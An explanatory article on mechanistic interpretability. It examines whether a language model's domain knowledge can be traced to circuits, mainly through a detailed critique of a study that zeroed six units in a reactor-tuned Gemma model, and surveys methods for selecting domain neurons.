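# Can domain knowledge in a language model be traced to verifiable circuits?

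## Neurons, circuits and what tracing knowledge would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers record the numbers that pass through a trained model, change some of them and observe what happens to the answer. One line of this work is based on the idea that what a language model knows about a field such as medicine or reactor safety sits in a small set of internal parts, which an inspector could find and check. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, applied the idea to a small model trained further on reactor documents, and described the result as tracing domain expertise to "verifiable neural circuits". "Knowledge", "circuit" and "verifiable" each have several meanings, and a result about one meaning can easily be mistaken for a result about another.

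### From a reactor question to the next word

A boiling-water reactor has an emergency system called High-Pressure Coolant Injection (HPCI), which pumps water into the reactor vessel after a small leak. Its pump runs on steam from the reactor, so it can still work in a station blackout, when the plant loses all alternating current. A language model that has learned this fact should complete "The High-Pressure Coolant Injection pump runs on" with "steam".

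Almost every current language model is a transformer. To get a transformer to "steam", software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. The model then keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back in.

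Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. At the last token, "on", the vector starts out holding little more than the word "on". Attention heads, which work in parallel inside the block, weigh up the earlier tokens and copy across a mixture of what those positions hold, for instance that the sentence is about a pump and that the pump belongs to high-pressure injection. The feed-forward or MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer in roughly this way, with *h* for the residual stream and σ for the nonlinear function:

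*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*_next = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′), where MLP(*h*′) = W₂ σ(W₁*h*′ + b₁) + b₂

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "on" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores to probabilities, the model emits a token, and the process repeats with that token added. In this picture, knowing that the pump runs on steam means giving "steam" a higher score than "electricity" or "diesel" in the right contexts.

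The common description of attention as fetching information and MLP blocks as storing facts is roughly right for some model families. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, attention contributes more to factual recall than the MLP blocks.

### A neuron and an output coordinate

An MLP neuron is one of the numbers inside the MLP block, after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix, called the output projection. Many newer models also multiply these numbers by a gate, but the neuron is still the value just before the output projection. An MLP output coordinate is one of the numbers the block outputs. People call both "neurons", but they behave quite differently.

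Suppose the last MLP block has two neurons, A and B, and the residual stream has two coordinates. On the pump sentence, A has the value 3 and B has the value 2. The second matrix multiplies A's value by (2, 1) and B's value by (−1, 1), and the block adds the sum to the stream. The block's output is 3 × (2, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (4, 5). Suppose also that the block's contribution to the score for "steam" is the sum of its output's two coordinates, which here is 9.

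| Set to zero | Block's output | Contribution to "steam" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 5) | 9 |
| Neuron A | (−2, 2) | 0 |
| Neuron B | (6, 3) | 9 |
| Output coordinate 1 | (0, 5) | 5 |
| Output coordinate 2 | (4, 0) | 4 |

Neuron A accounts for the whole score for "steam", and neuron B's net contribution is zero. Zeroing output coordinate 1 lowers the score by 4 points, but this doesn't switch off either neuron. It removes a blend of +6 from A and −2 from B, and leaves A's other 3 points in coordinate 2. A coordinate can also be zero while both neurons are firing, as coordinate 1 is when B is raised to 6. The blending is far worse in real models because an MLP block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates.

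A deeper reason to treat the two differently is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a meaningful unit of the computation. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would give a model with exactly the same behaviour but entirely different coordinates. In practice, the coordinates do have some special status, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each dimension separately. The practical difference is still large. When Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree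 with their subjects, they needed about 100 times fewer MLP neurons than MLP output coordinates. The distinction matters for the reactor result because Lee's intervention zeroes entries of the final MLP layer's output tensor.

### Ablation, patching, circuits and fine-tuning

A component's activation is the value it takes on a given input. Ablation replaces that value with an uninformative one to see what the model loses. The crudest replacement is zero. Another is the component's average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning in the model.

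Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a component's activation with the one from another input. For example, the correct continuation of "The Low-Pressure Coolant Injection pump runs on" is "electricity". The experimenter runs the model on this sentence and saves the activations, then runs it on the high-pressure sentence while overwriting one component's activation with its saved value. If the score for "steam" falls and the score for "electricity" rises, that component carries information that distinguishes the two pumps. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest.

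Copying the component from the low-pressure run into the high-pressure one tests whether the model needs it to produce "steam". Copying the other way tests whether the component is enough to bring "steam" back. The results can differ. If the model needs two neurons together, restoring only one does not bring back "steam". If either neuron can produce "steam" without the other, removing only one changes nothing, and a careless analyst may wrongly rule out both. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work showing this kind of backup, in which other components made up for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution.

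Patching can also miss components that matter for domain knowledge. Both sentences are about reactor pumps, so a component that represents the general topic of reactor engineering has much the same value in both runs, and the test doesn't detect it. The pair isolates one fact about one pump, not the model's wider knowledge of the field.

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Its nodes are model components, and its edges are the influences between them. A list of neurons without edges is not yet a circuit in this sense. The nodes may be whole attention heads and MLP blocks or single neurons. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. A circuit may cover a single prompt or a whole task. Researchers score circuits mainly on faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour)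 and completeness (whether the behaviour disappears without it).

Most studies of domain knowledge start from a general model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this while training far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction built from two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + *s*BA, where *s* is a fixed scale. For a matrix of 1,000 by 4,000, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 4 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting Lee used, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,000, so LoRA adjusts 40,000. Lee applied these corrections to both the attention and the MLP blocks. A neuron near the output can therefore change its activity because training altered a much earlier layer, so the change alone is poor evidence that the neuron stores the new knowledge.

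### Three things called domain knowledge

An engineer who says that a model knows about reactors could mean one of three things. The model may recall facts, such as that the HPCI pump runs on steam. It may apply rules and procedures. For example, if told that the pump's controls depend on direct current from the station batteries, it can work out that the pump will lose its controls when the batteries run out. Or it may write like a reactor engineer, in short declarative sentences about makeup water and depressurisation, which it can do even if it gets facts about the pump wrong.

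Fine-tuning can teach a model a style well but new facts poorly. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in two experiments. In one, they trained it to write in each of ten tones, and a second model matched its answers to the tones with 96.3% accuracy. In the other, they trained it on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its knowledge cutoff, and it scored 11% on exam-style questions about them. But across some 4,000 further runs, question-and-answer pairs taught facts much better than articles did. The tuned models were still generally poor at using new facts in multi-step reasoning, including facts they could state when asked directly.

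The tests also mix recall with reasoning. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks and found that only 32.8% require complex reasoning. Models consistently did worse on the reasoning questions. Searching for "medical knowledge" neurons with such a benchmark therefore mostly means searching for neurons involved in recall.

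It is unsettled whether the different abilities use different parts of the model. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) identified components of a Qwen model that were more active on factual questions and others that were more active on reasoning puzzles. Disabling the recall components cut recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components cut reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%, while disabling the same number of random components cut each by 2%. This is the right kind of experiment, but it had only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for five tasks about linguistic form with circuits for five tasks about using language. The two groups do not separate by which components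 they share, but a divide looks more plausible when measured by how well a circuit for one task performs the others.

A language model can learn a fact and still fail to recall it when the question is worded differently. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model on the capitals of invented countries, written only as statements. It gave the right capital 99.5% of the time after "The capital of X is" and 0.0% of the time after "- Capital of X:". A second model, which had seen other facts in five different wordings before identical training on those capitals, reached 97.7% on the list form. The first model had also learned the facts. When the researchers replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the state from the statement form, its list-form accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3%. So if removing a component ruins an answer, that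 component may hold the fact, or it may only help the model retrieve the fact for that wording.

### Five claims of increasing strength

"We have traced the model's reactor knowledge to these components" could mean any of the following:

1. Activity: the components are more active on reactor text than on other text.
2. Harm: removing them makes the model's reactor answers worse.
3. Sufficiency: the set is enough, by itself, to produce those answers.
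4. Understanding: researchers know what steps the set carries out.
5. Range: the account holds over a stated range of inputs.

Testing for activity requires only recordings of a component on reactor text and on comparison text of similar length and format. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence by the three rungs of a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Recordings are on the bottom rung, association. They show that a component's activity goes along with the subject, but not that the model uses that activity. Such findings are also easy to get. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes, about a related problem, that information can be easy to read inside a network simply because the relevant words are in the prompt. Similarly, a neuron that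 responds to the string "reactor" would pass a test for activity on reactor text.

Researchers have to intervene on the components to establish that losing them harms the model's answers. The intervention needs two comparisons, both of which Barez and colleagues recommend. The first is to ablate an equal number of random components, because any damage tends to make answers worse. The second is to test unrelated abilities, because the components may support English in general. Even then, an average drop in performance over a test set doesn't show whether any particular answer depended on the components. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a counterfactual question, which has no definite answer until we specify what else in the model stays fixed.

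To test whether a set of components is sufficient, researchers keep it, ablate everything else, and check whether the model still gives the same answers. Removing a sufficient set does not necessarily harm the answers, since a backup elsewhere might do the same job, and more than one set may be sufficient. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

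A toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why finding a sufficient component isn't enough to understand a mechanism. An imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Patching that neuron's activation into a run on random words makes the model output "Prize", so the neuron is sufficient, but this result doesn't reveal the attention head. For the reactor pump, understanding would mean identifying where the model represents "high-pressure" and where it connects that to steam, and then correctly predicting the effect of swapping the intermediate values.

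Tracing knowledge to a circuit would also mean having grounds to prefer that account to others that fit the same measurements. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, write that "Validation is not identification." A good score shows that an account is consistent with the model, but several incompatible accounts may share that score. They reviewed ten interpretability papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five of the ten treated a validation score as causal support without further argument. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it illustrates the habit but is weak evidence of how common it is.

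To support a claim about range, a researcher first has to specify which plant systems and wordings the range covers, and whether it includes accidents as well as normal operation. The researcher then has to sample across that range or give a proof that covers it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't show how a model behaves outside the prompts used. The invented capitals show how small a change can break the behaviour, since moving the request into a list, with a dash before it and a colon after it, cut accuracy from nearly perfect to zero.

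"Verifiable" can describe any of the five. Anyone with the model's weights can verify that a neuron's average activation rose after fine-tuning. That check is exact and repeatable, but it provides almost no evidence that the model knows when to depressurise a reactor. Interpretability claims often suggest more than was verified. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half allow a stronger reading than the method supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

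## A worked case: tracing reactor knowledge to six units

Lee fine-tuned Gemma-3-1b-it, a small open-weight chat model from Google with about a billion parameters, on 1,304 generated question-and-answer pairs about boiling-water reactors. Lee then found units whose activity had changed a lot during this training and switched them off, which made the answers slightly worse. Lee concluded that the method offers a pathway to "nuclear-grade" assurance for AI. The design is simple enough for a reader to check most of the reasoning by hand, and much of that reasoning doesn't hold up.

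### The experiment

Lee put the same evaluation questions to the base and tuned models and recorded activations in the last of the 26 MLP layers. For each unit in that layer, Lee averaged the activation in each model and took the difference. Lee then studied six units with large differences (176, 560, 890, 941, 1066 and 1086). Training raised the average activation of units 1066 and 1086 the most, and lowered that of unit 941. Lee calls all six neurons, but "unit" is a safer word because they may not be neurons in the usual sense.

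Lee tested the units by setting their activations to zero while the tuned model wrote its answers, first one unit at a time and then all six together. Lee scored every answer with sentence BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Lee then compared the scores before and after zeroing with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score changes on each question by size and checks whether the decreases outweigh the increases by more than chance would explain.

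| Model | Mean BLEU |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.027 |
| Tuned | 0.150 |
| Tuned, six units silenced | 0.139 |

The drop from silencing all six units was statistically significant. Silencing 1066 or 1086 alone also produced a small but significant drop, while silencing any of the other four alone did not. Silencing 890 did not change the score, and silencing 560 raised it slightly. Lee interprets the results to mean that the model's expertise lies in a circuit whose members work together, with 1066 and 1086 as "hub neurons".

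Fine-tuning raised the BLEU score by 0.123, and silencing the six units lowered it by 0.011, or about 9% of the gain. With those units silenced, the model still scores about five times as high as the base model. So most of what the model learned from fine-tuning, as measured by BLEU, remains without them.

In Lee's favour, six units are a tiny part of the layer, and a 9% drop could be large for so few. Judging that would require silencing other sets of six units, and Lee reports no such comparison. The Wilcoxon test shows that the drop recurs across questions, but a consistent drop could still be small, or could occur with any six units.

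Lee also used the same evaluation questions to choose the units and to test them. This is less serious than if Lee had chosen the units for their effect on the score, because a unit's activity can change without affecting BLEU. But the six units may respond to something particular to those questions, such as a recurring phrase, and Lee didn't test them on new questions, which could have revealed this.

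### What BLEU rewards

BLEU counts how many of an answer's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ for those four proportions, the score is

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^¼

where *b* is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. If the reference has *r* words and the answer has a smaller number *c*, then *b* = exp(1 − *r*/*c*). Otherwise *b* is 1.

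Suppose the reference answer is "The HPCI pump runs on steam during a station blackout". An answer that replaces "steam" with "electricity" is false, and dangerous, because the plant has lost its AC power. It still scores 0.66, because it keeps 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 word pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 four-word sequences. The answer "Reactor steam drives it, so losing AC power doesn't stop it" is true but scores 0, sharing only one word with the reference.

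Lee acknowledges among the limitations that BLEU does not verify factual accuracy, and leaves a better metric to future work. Without a measure of accuracy, the study can't establish that the tuned model contains more knowledge about reactors than the base model, or therefore that there was new knowledge to trace.

Fine-tuning also changed the style of the answers. Their average length fell from 71.4 words to 22.9. The base model opened with chatter such as "You've hit on a really important and complex question!", while the tuned model answered directly. If the reference has 23 words, a 71-word answer that contains it word for word would get a BLEU score of about 0.31, while the reference alone would score 1. A model could therefore triple its score by dropping the padding, without learning anything about reactors. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning taught tone far more easily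 than facts, which makes this plausible. Lee reasonably reads the shorter answers and higher scores as a sign of clearer and more precise language, but a model can write more clearly without knowing more about reactors.

The three answers Lee prints to show the damage from silencing have a related problem. Asked about the Automatic Depressurization System (ADS), which lowers reactor pressure so that low-pressure pumps can inject water, the tuned model gave a 42-word answer covering the system's purpose and the signals that start it. With the six units silenced, it answered "The ADS reduces pressure in the reactor," which is true but only 7 words long. If the reference answer was as long as the tuned model's, the penalty for short answers alone would multiply the score by exp(−5), or about 0.007.

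The other two pairs follow the same pattern. Across all three questions, the answers shrink from 131 words to 36, and none of the short answers is plainly wrong. The long answers are also unusually long for the tuned model, at about twice its average length.

With the units silenced, the model's answer about a station blackout no longer mentions that the HPCI pump runs on steam and needs battery power for its controls, details that an operator would notice were missing. But a model can omit a fact it still encodes. Asking the silenced model directly what drives the pump would show whether the fact was lost or only omitted. If it answers "steam", the units affect how much the model writes, and the fact is stored elsewhere.

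### Does the group act as a circuit?

Most of the units had no significant effect when silenced alone, but silencing all six together did. Six independent experts with small contributions would produce this pattern, so Lee is wrong to argue that it "refutes" a simple picture in which each unit is an independent expert. If silencing each unit alone lowered BLEU by 0.002, a test could easily miss all six drops, and silencing them together would still lower it by 0.012, slightly more than the drop Lee found. Evidence that the units interact would be a joint drop larger than the sum of the six single drops, with an error bar on the difference. Unit 560 would count as a negative drop in that sum, since silencing it raised the score.

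The position of the units makes interaction unlikely. All six are in the same layer, so none can feed another while the model computes a token. This is also the last layer, so no later attention or MLP block uses their outputs, and only rescaling steps and the matrix that produces the token scores remain. A diagram of this "circuit" would show six parallel arrows to the output. Calling 1066 a "hub" is misleading because none of the other five units connects through it.

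Even a joint drop larger than the sum of the separate drops might not mean that the units interact, because a small change in token scores can change which word the model writes. Suppose "steam" scores 5 points higher than "electricity", and two units each contribute 3 points to that lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 2, so the model still writes "steam". Removing both puts "electricity" ahead by 1, so the answer changes even though the two contributions simply add up. The wrong word then becomes part of the model's input and affects the rest of the answer. An experimenter can avoid both problems by measuring token scores on a fixed text instead of grading freely generated answers.

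Lee recorded only the final MLP layer and found six nodes, but did not trace any edges. A circuit for the pump question would have to include whatever earlier parts of the model recognise the high-pressure system and connect it to steam.

### Roles from single answers

Lee also gives each unit a job, based on reading the answers that the model wrote with and without it.

| Unit | Proposed role | Main evidence |
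|---|---|---|
| 1066, 1086 | Core technical concepts and names | With 1066 silenced, one answer lost the name of an institution |
| 176 | If-then logic of procedures | With it silenced, one answer became nonsense |
| 941 | Suppressing general, chatty language | The base model was chatty and garbled an acronym |
| 560 | Over-simplifying | With it silenced, one answer gained a missing reason |
| 890 | Redundant or very specialised | Silencing it changed nothing |

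The example for unit 1066 concerns updates to Sweden's severe accident mitigation guidelines (SAMG), which plant staff follow once the core is damaged or about to be. The tuned model's answer included the term "Swedish Defense Equipment (SDEk)". With the unit silenced, the answer included only "a new version of the SAMG system", which Lee counts as a loss of technical terminology.

But the name appears to be invented. Lee's reference list includes the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BWR Severe Accident Mitigation Guidelines (SAMG) Information Compilation* (2025), a survey of practice in eight countries and economies. The Swedish body it describes is the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), which ordered plant operators in 2016 to improve their guidelines. The survey's list of abbreviations includes SSM but not SDEk. It also reports that the operators were renewing their guidelines, so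 the vague answer is closer to the document than the specific one. So in Lee's main example of a unit that supplies technical facts, silencing the unit probably removed an error, which may have come from a faulty training pair.

The evidence for unit 941 comes from the base model's output, with no units silenced. That model wrote in a chatty style and expanded BWR as "Bushel-Wall Reactor". Training lowered the unit's value, and Lee infers that this helped stop such habits. If so, the unit would promote chatty language, and Lee's name for it, "Generalist Language Suppressor", would be backwards. Lee also mistakenly lists the garbled acronym among the failures seen when silencing units. The natural test is to raise 941 in the tuned model to its base-model value and see whether the chatty style returns.

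Something similar happens with unit 560. Asked why jet pumps need a certain water level, the tuned model answered that it lets them run "effectively and efficiently". With 560 silenced, the model also said that the water level prevents damage to the pump. Yet Lee classifies the return of this safety warning as a failure caused by silencing, a degradation of "equipment protection logic".

For unit 176, Lee used a question about when staff should move from the emergency operating procedures, which are meant to prevent core damage, to the SAMG. With the unit silenced, the model produced nonsense about an "S" sequence. This is weak evidence about if-then logic, because one badly chosen word can make the text that follows incoherent.

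An experimenter could test the logic by varying the "if" condition. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, German plants make the switch when the core temperature has been above 336°C for more than 10 minutes, or when the radiation dose rate in part of the containment passes a limit. The experimenter could give the model that rule, keep the dose rate low, and ask about 15 minutes at 350°C and then 15 minutes at 320°C. If a unit carries the logic, it should affect whether the answer changes between the two cases. Giving the model the rule also avoids a flaw in the original question, which has no single right answer unless it names a country. Finland uses water level and a time limit, or a failed reactor shutdown, and Spain has five separate criteria.

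Unit 890 is the most informative of the six. Lee selected it for its large change in activity, but silencing it changed neither the score nor any answer Lee looked at. Lee suggests that other units compensate for it, or that it serves some narrow context missing from the evaluation questions. Either could be true, but the simpler explanation is that the answers never depended on it, and that a large change in activity is a poor guide to which units matter. Whatever the reason, a circuit shouldn't contain parts it can do without, so on Lee's own numbers 890 and 560 are both candidates for removal.

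Lee rightly introduces these roles as hypotheses. In the conclusion, without further evidence, Lee calls them failure patterns that "can be traced to identifiable neural components" and proposes basing acceptance tests for nuclear software on them.

### Six neurons or six output coordinates

In most software, the output tensor that Lee's intervention edits would hold MLP output coordinates, not neurons. The unit numbers are further evidence of this. The configuration file for Gemma-3-1b-it on Hugging Face lists a residual stream width of 1,152 and 6,912 neurons per MLP block. Lee's highest unit number is 1086, so all six would fit in the narrower vector. Neurons inside an MLP block have no natural order, so the numbers of six real neurons should be spread between 0 and 6,911. The chance that six picked at random would all fall below 1,152 is about 1 in 47,000.

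This is strong evidence, though still an inference. Lee's released code should settle it, because the tensor that the intervention edits is either 1,152 or 6,912 numbers wide.

If the six units are output coordinates, the headline claim that "Neuron 1066 encodes technical concepts" becomes a statement about one axis of a shared vector, which is a poor basis for a circuit. The word "suppressed" also becomes hard to interpret, because a coordinate can be positive or negative. A fall from 2 to −6 lowers its value but makes its influence stronger, in the opposite direction. Setting a coordinate to zero is also different from turning it off. If it normally sits near −20, the change pushes the model into a state far from any that occurred in training.

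Another complication is that Gemma 3 rescales the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), a set of interpretability tools for these models, uses the MLP outputs after this step. The rescaling divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all the coordinates, so if Lee's intervention comes before it, zeroing a few large coordinates makes all the others grow. For example, if the six account for 19% of the sum of squares, removing them multiplies the remaining 1,146 coordinates by 1/√0.81, or about 1.11. Part of the drop in BLEU could then come from this growth rather than from losing what the six carry.

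Lee's method would tend to pick large coordinates because it ranks coordinates by raw change. A coordinate that averages 100 and shifts by 5% moves by 5, while one that averages 1 and doubles moves by only 1. Large coordinates may serve a general function in the model.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied coordinates of this kind in the last layer of eight models. They call a coordinate an outlier if its value ranks among the most extreme 1% on at least half of all inputs. In most of the models, these coordinates push the output towards common words such as "the" and "in". Setting 36 of them to zero in Pythia-12b, an open research model, cut its accuracy at predicting the next word of Wikipedia text from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points in every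 model. A few last-layer coordinates can therefore strongly affect accuracy without holding knowledge of any subject, and zeroing them would worsen answers about reactors along with all other answers.

It is far from certain that Lee's six are outliers of this sort. The one Gemma model that Macocco and colleagues tested, with nine billion parameters, was an exception, since zeroing its six outlier coordinates lowered accuracy only from 48.4% to 48.0%. Macocco and colleagues also looked at the layer's final output, to which the MLP block is only one contributor. The effects don't match well either. Without their outliers, seven of the eight models used a wider range of words, whereas Lee's silenced model wrote shorter and blander answers. An experimenter could easily check by running the tuned model on ordinary text and seeing where the six rank by typical size.

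### What would strengthen the claim

Lee intervened on the units as well as recording their activity, and reported the awkward results for units 560 and 890 along with the helpful ones. Lee also acknowledges that working out what a circuit represents will take other techniques, and released code that lets others repeat the work. The evidence supports the first of the five claims set out earlier, activity, in the sense that these units behave differently after training. It partly supports the second, harm.

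To establish harm, the experiment needs an outcome that depends on facts. For one fact, it could use the score for "steam" minus the score for "electricity" after "The High-Pressure Coolant Injection pump runs on". A few hundred such items would make a test. Answer length, chattiness and derailed sentences can't directly affect this measure.

Instead of zeroing the six units, the experimenter should run the base and tuned models on identical text and overwrite the six values in the tuned model with those from the base model. This undoes what tuning changed in these units but keeps the rest of what they compute. Using identical text also prevents differences in activation that arise only because the two models wrote different words. As controls, the experimenter should repeat the replacement on other sets of six units with activations of similar size, and also test it on questions about unrelated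 subjects.

Choosing the units with half of the questions and testing them on reworded versions of the other half would show whether they matter beyond the sentences used to choose them. Separating knowledge from style requires a second fine-tuned model. This could be another copy of Gemma, trained on 1,304 short, formal answers about a different subject, such as railway signalling, and matched in length to the reactor answers. If the same six units change most, they have to do with the format of the answers. If different units change most, and the original six matter only for reactor facts, Lee's claim becomes much more credible.

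To test the third claim, sufficiency, the experimenter would copy in the other direction, inserting the six values from the tuned model into the base model and checking whether "steam" becomes more likely relative to "electricity". The 9% figure doesn't predict the result, because silencing a component can understate its role when the model has a backup. If the base model starts to get reactor facts right, those six values carry enough of what training added to produce the answers. Otherwise, the evidence supports only the earlier claim of harm.

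The result would still need edges to count as a circuit, and tools for finding them now exist for this model. McDougall and colleagues released sparse replacements for every layer of Gemma 3 1B, including the chat version that Lee started from. With attention held fixed, the direct connections between the replacements' features are linear, so a researcher can trace an influence on "steam" backwards through the layers. However, the replacements for the chat version were trained on general conversations with the original model, so a researcher would first need to check that they still reproduce the activations of a copy fine-tuned on reactors.

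## Finding neurons that respond to a domain

Lee chose six units because their average activity changed a lot during fine-tuning. Other researchers compare activity across subjects instead of across models, or look for neurons that affect a particular answer. The kind of neuron they find depends largely on the method. A domain neuron is one that scores higher on text from one field under the chosen method. The term does not imply expertise, since a neuron that responds to punctuation can qualify.

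### Four ways to score a neuron

Most selection methods belong to one of four families. In the table, *a* is the neuron's activation.

| Method | Input | Score | Neurons selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | Text from the domain and other text, or one text run through two models | mean of *a* in the first case − mean of *a* in the second | Largest difference |
| Entropy | Text from several domains | *H* = −Σ *q*ₖ log₂ *q*ₖ | Lowest entropy |
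| Gradient | Pairs of prompts with different correct answers | (*a* on first prompt − *a* on second) × ∂*L*/∂*a* | Largest score |
| Probe | Activations labelled by domain | P(domain) = σ(Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + *b*) | Largest weights *w* |

In the entropy formula, *q*ₖ is the share of the neuron's total activity that falls in domain *k*, so a neuron active in only one domain has an entropy of zero. In the gradient formula, *L* is the difference between the model's scores for two answers, such as the score for "steam" minus the score for "electricity". The gradient ∂*L*/∂*a* is how fast that difference changes as the neuron's activation rises. Multiplying the two terms estimates how activation patching would affect the answer, and software can compute this estimate for every neuron at once. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, and σ maps its output to between 0 and 1. A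 penalty on the probe's weights can push most of them to zero, which leaves a short list of neurons.

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on every token in a capitalised abbreviation and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that abbreviations such as HPCI and ADS make up 10% of the tokens in reactor documents, but only 1% in texts about cooking, football and poetry. The neuron then averages 0.5 on reactor text and 0.05 on each of the others. The activation difference is large, and the entropy is about 1.15 bits, well below the 2 bits of a neuron equally active on all four subjects. A probe trained to recognise reactor text could also give the neuron a large weight. So three of the methods could select this neuron, although it would respond just as strongly to abbreviations in a telecommunications manual.

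The gradient method would reject a neuron that only tracks the number of abbreviations. "The HPCI pump runs on" and "The LPCI pump runs on" contain the same number, so the neuron's activation is the same for both and its score is zero. But if the prompts spell out the names, a neuron that detects the word "high" could score well. If its activation is 4 for "High-Pressure" and 1 for "Low-Pressure", and each point raises the preference for "steam" by 0.5, its score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The model does use this neuron to answer the question, but the neuron might respond just as strongly to "high tide".

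Different methods can also point to different places in the same model. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, applied four techniques, including a gradient measure and the removal of whole layers, to five models. For Llama 3.3 70B, they located knowledge of diseases in layers 0–5 or possibly 27–37, and their results for drug dosages were inconclusive. Their maps identify layers rather than individual neurons. Removing a layer can show that the model performs worse without it, but a layer does so many things that the drop in performance is weak evidence of where medical knowledge is stored.

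### New text, new formats and shared words

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested whether a domain's neurons stay the same when the text changes. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Zhou and colleagues took six such models and nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each appeared once as ordinary text and once as multiple-choice questions, and code appeared only as ordinary text. They scored each neuron by

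importance = √(Σ (*pa*)²) × ‖*w*‖

where *p* is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert, the sum runs over all tokens, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of the vector that the output projection attaches to the neuron. This measures the total size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream. It doesn't compare domains, so a neuron that contributes heavily to all text would make it into every domain's set.

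They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, using half of the documents in each group, and repeated the selection on the other half. On average, the two sets from the same group shared 58–74% of their neurons, depending on the model, while sets from different groups shared 15–24%. In Qwen3-30B, for example, each set has 6,144 neurons per layer. Two sets from the same group shared about 4,060 of them, and sets from different groups shared about 1,000. Random sets would share 384.

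Some of this agreement comes from the router, which tends to send a given subject to the same experts. But if the two halves had matched only in the number of neurons from each expert, the Qwen3 sets would have shared 38% of their neurons, not 66%. The halves therefore also match on which neurons matter inside an expert.

The format of the text strongly affects which neurons are selected. When Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary text with multiple-choice questions on the same subject, the selected neurons overlapped by an average of only 35% across six models and four selection thresholds. Two samples in the same format overlapped by 61% for ordinary text and 67% for multiple choice, so changing the format removes almost half of the overlap. The 35% is still about twice the average overlap between different groups, which suggests that subject matters too. Overlap is also higher within groups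 than between them when all the texts have the same format.

Vocabulary explains only a small part of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the scoring using only tokens that occur in all the groups, the gap was still 74–91% of its original size. Only 6 to 11 kinds of token qualified, depending on the model, and they made up 9–16% of the text. The same token activates different neurons in a medical text and in a mathematical one, so these neurons depend on context. But the context in a medical text is itself full of medical words, so a neuron that represents "this text is about medicine" would pass the test without helping the model to diagnose anything.

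The overlaps establish activity, the first of the five claims, unusually well. They don't establish expertise, because the researchers could find them without checking whether the model got anything right.

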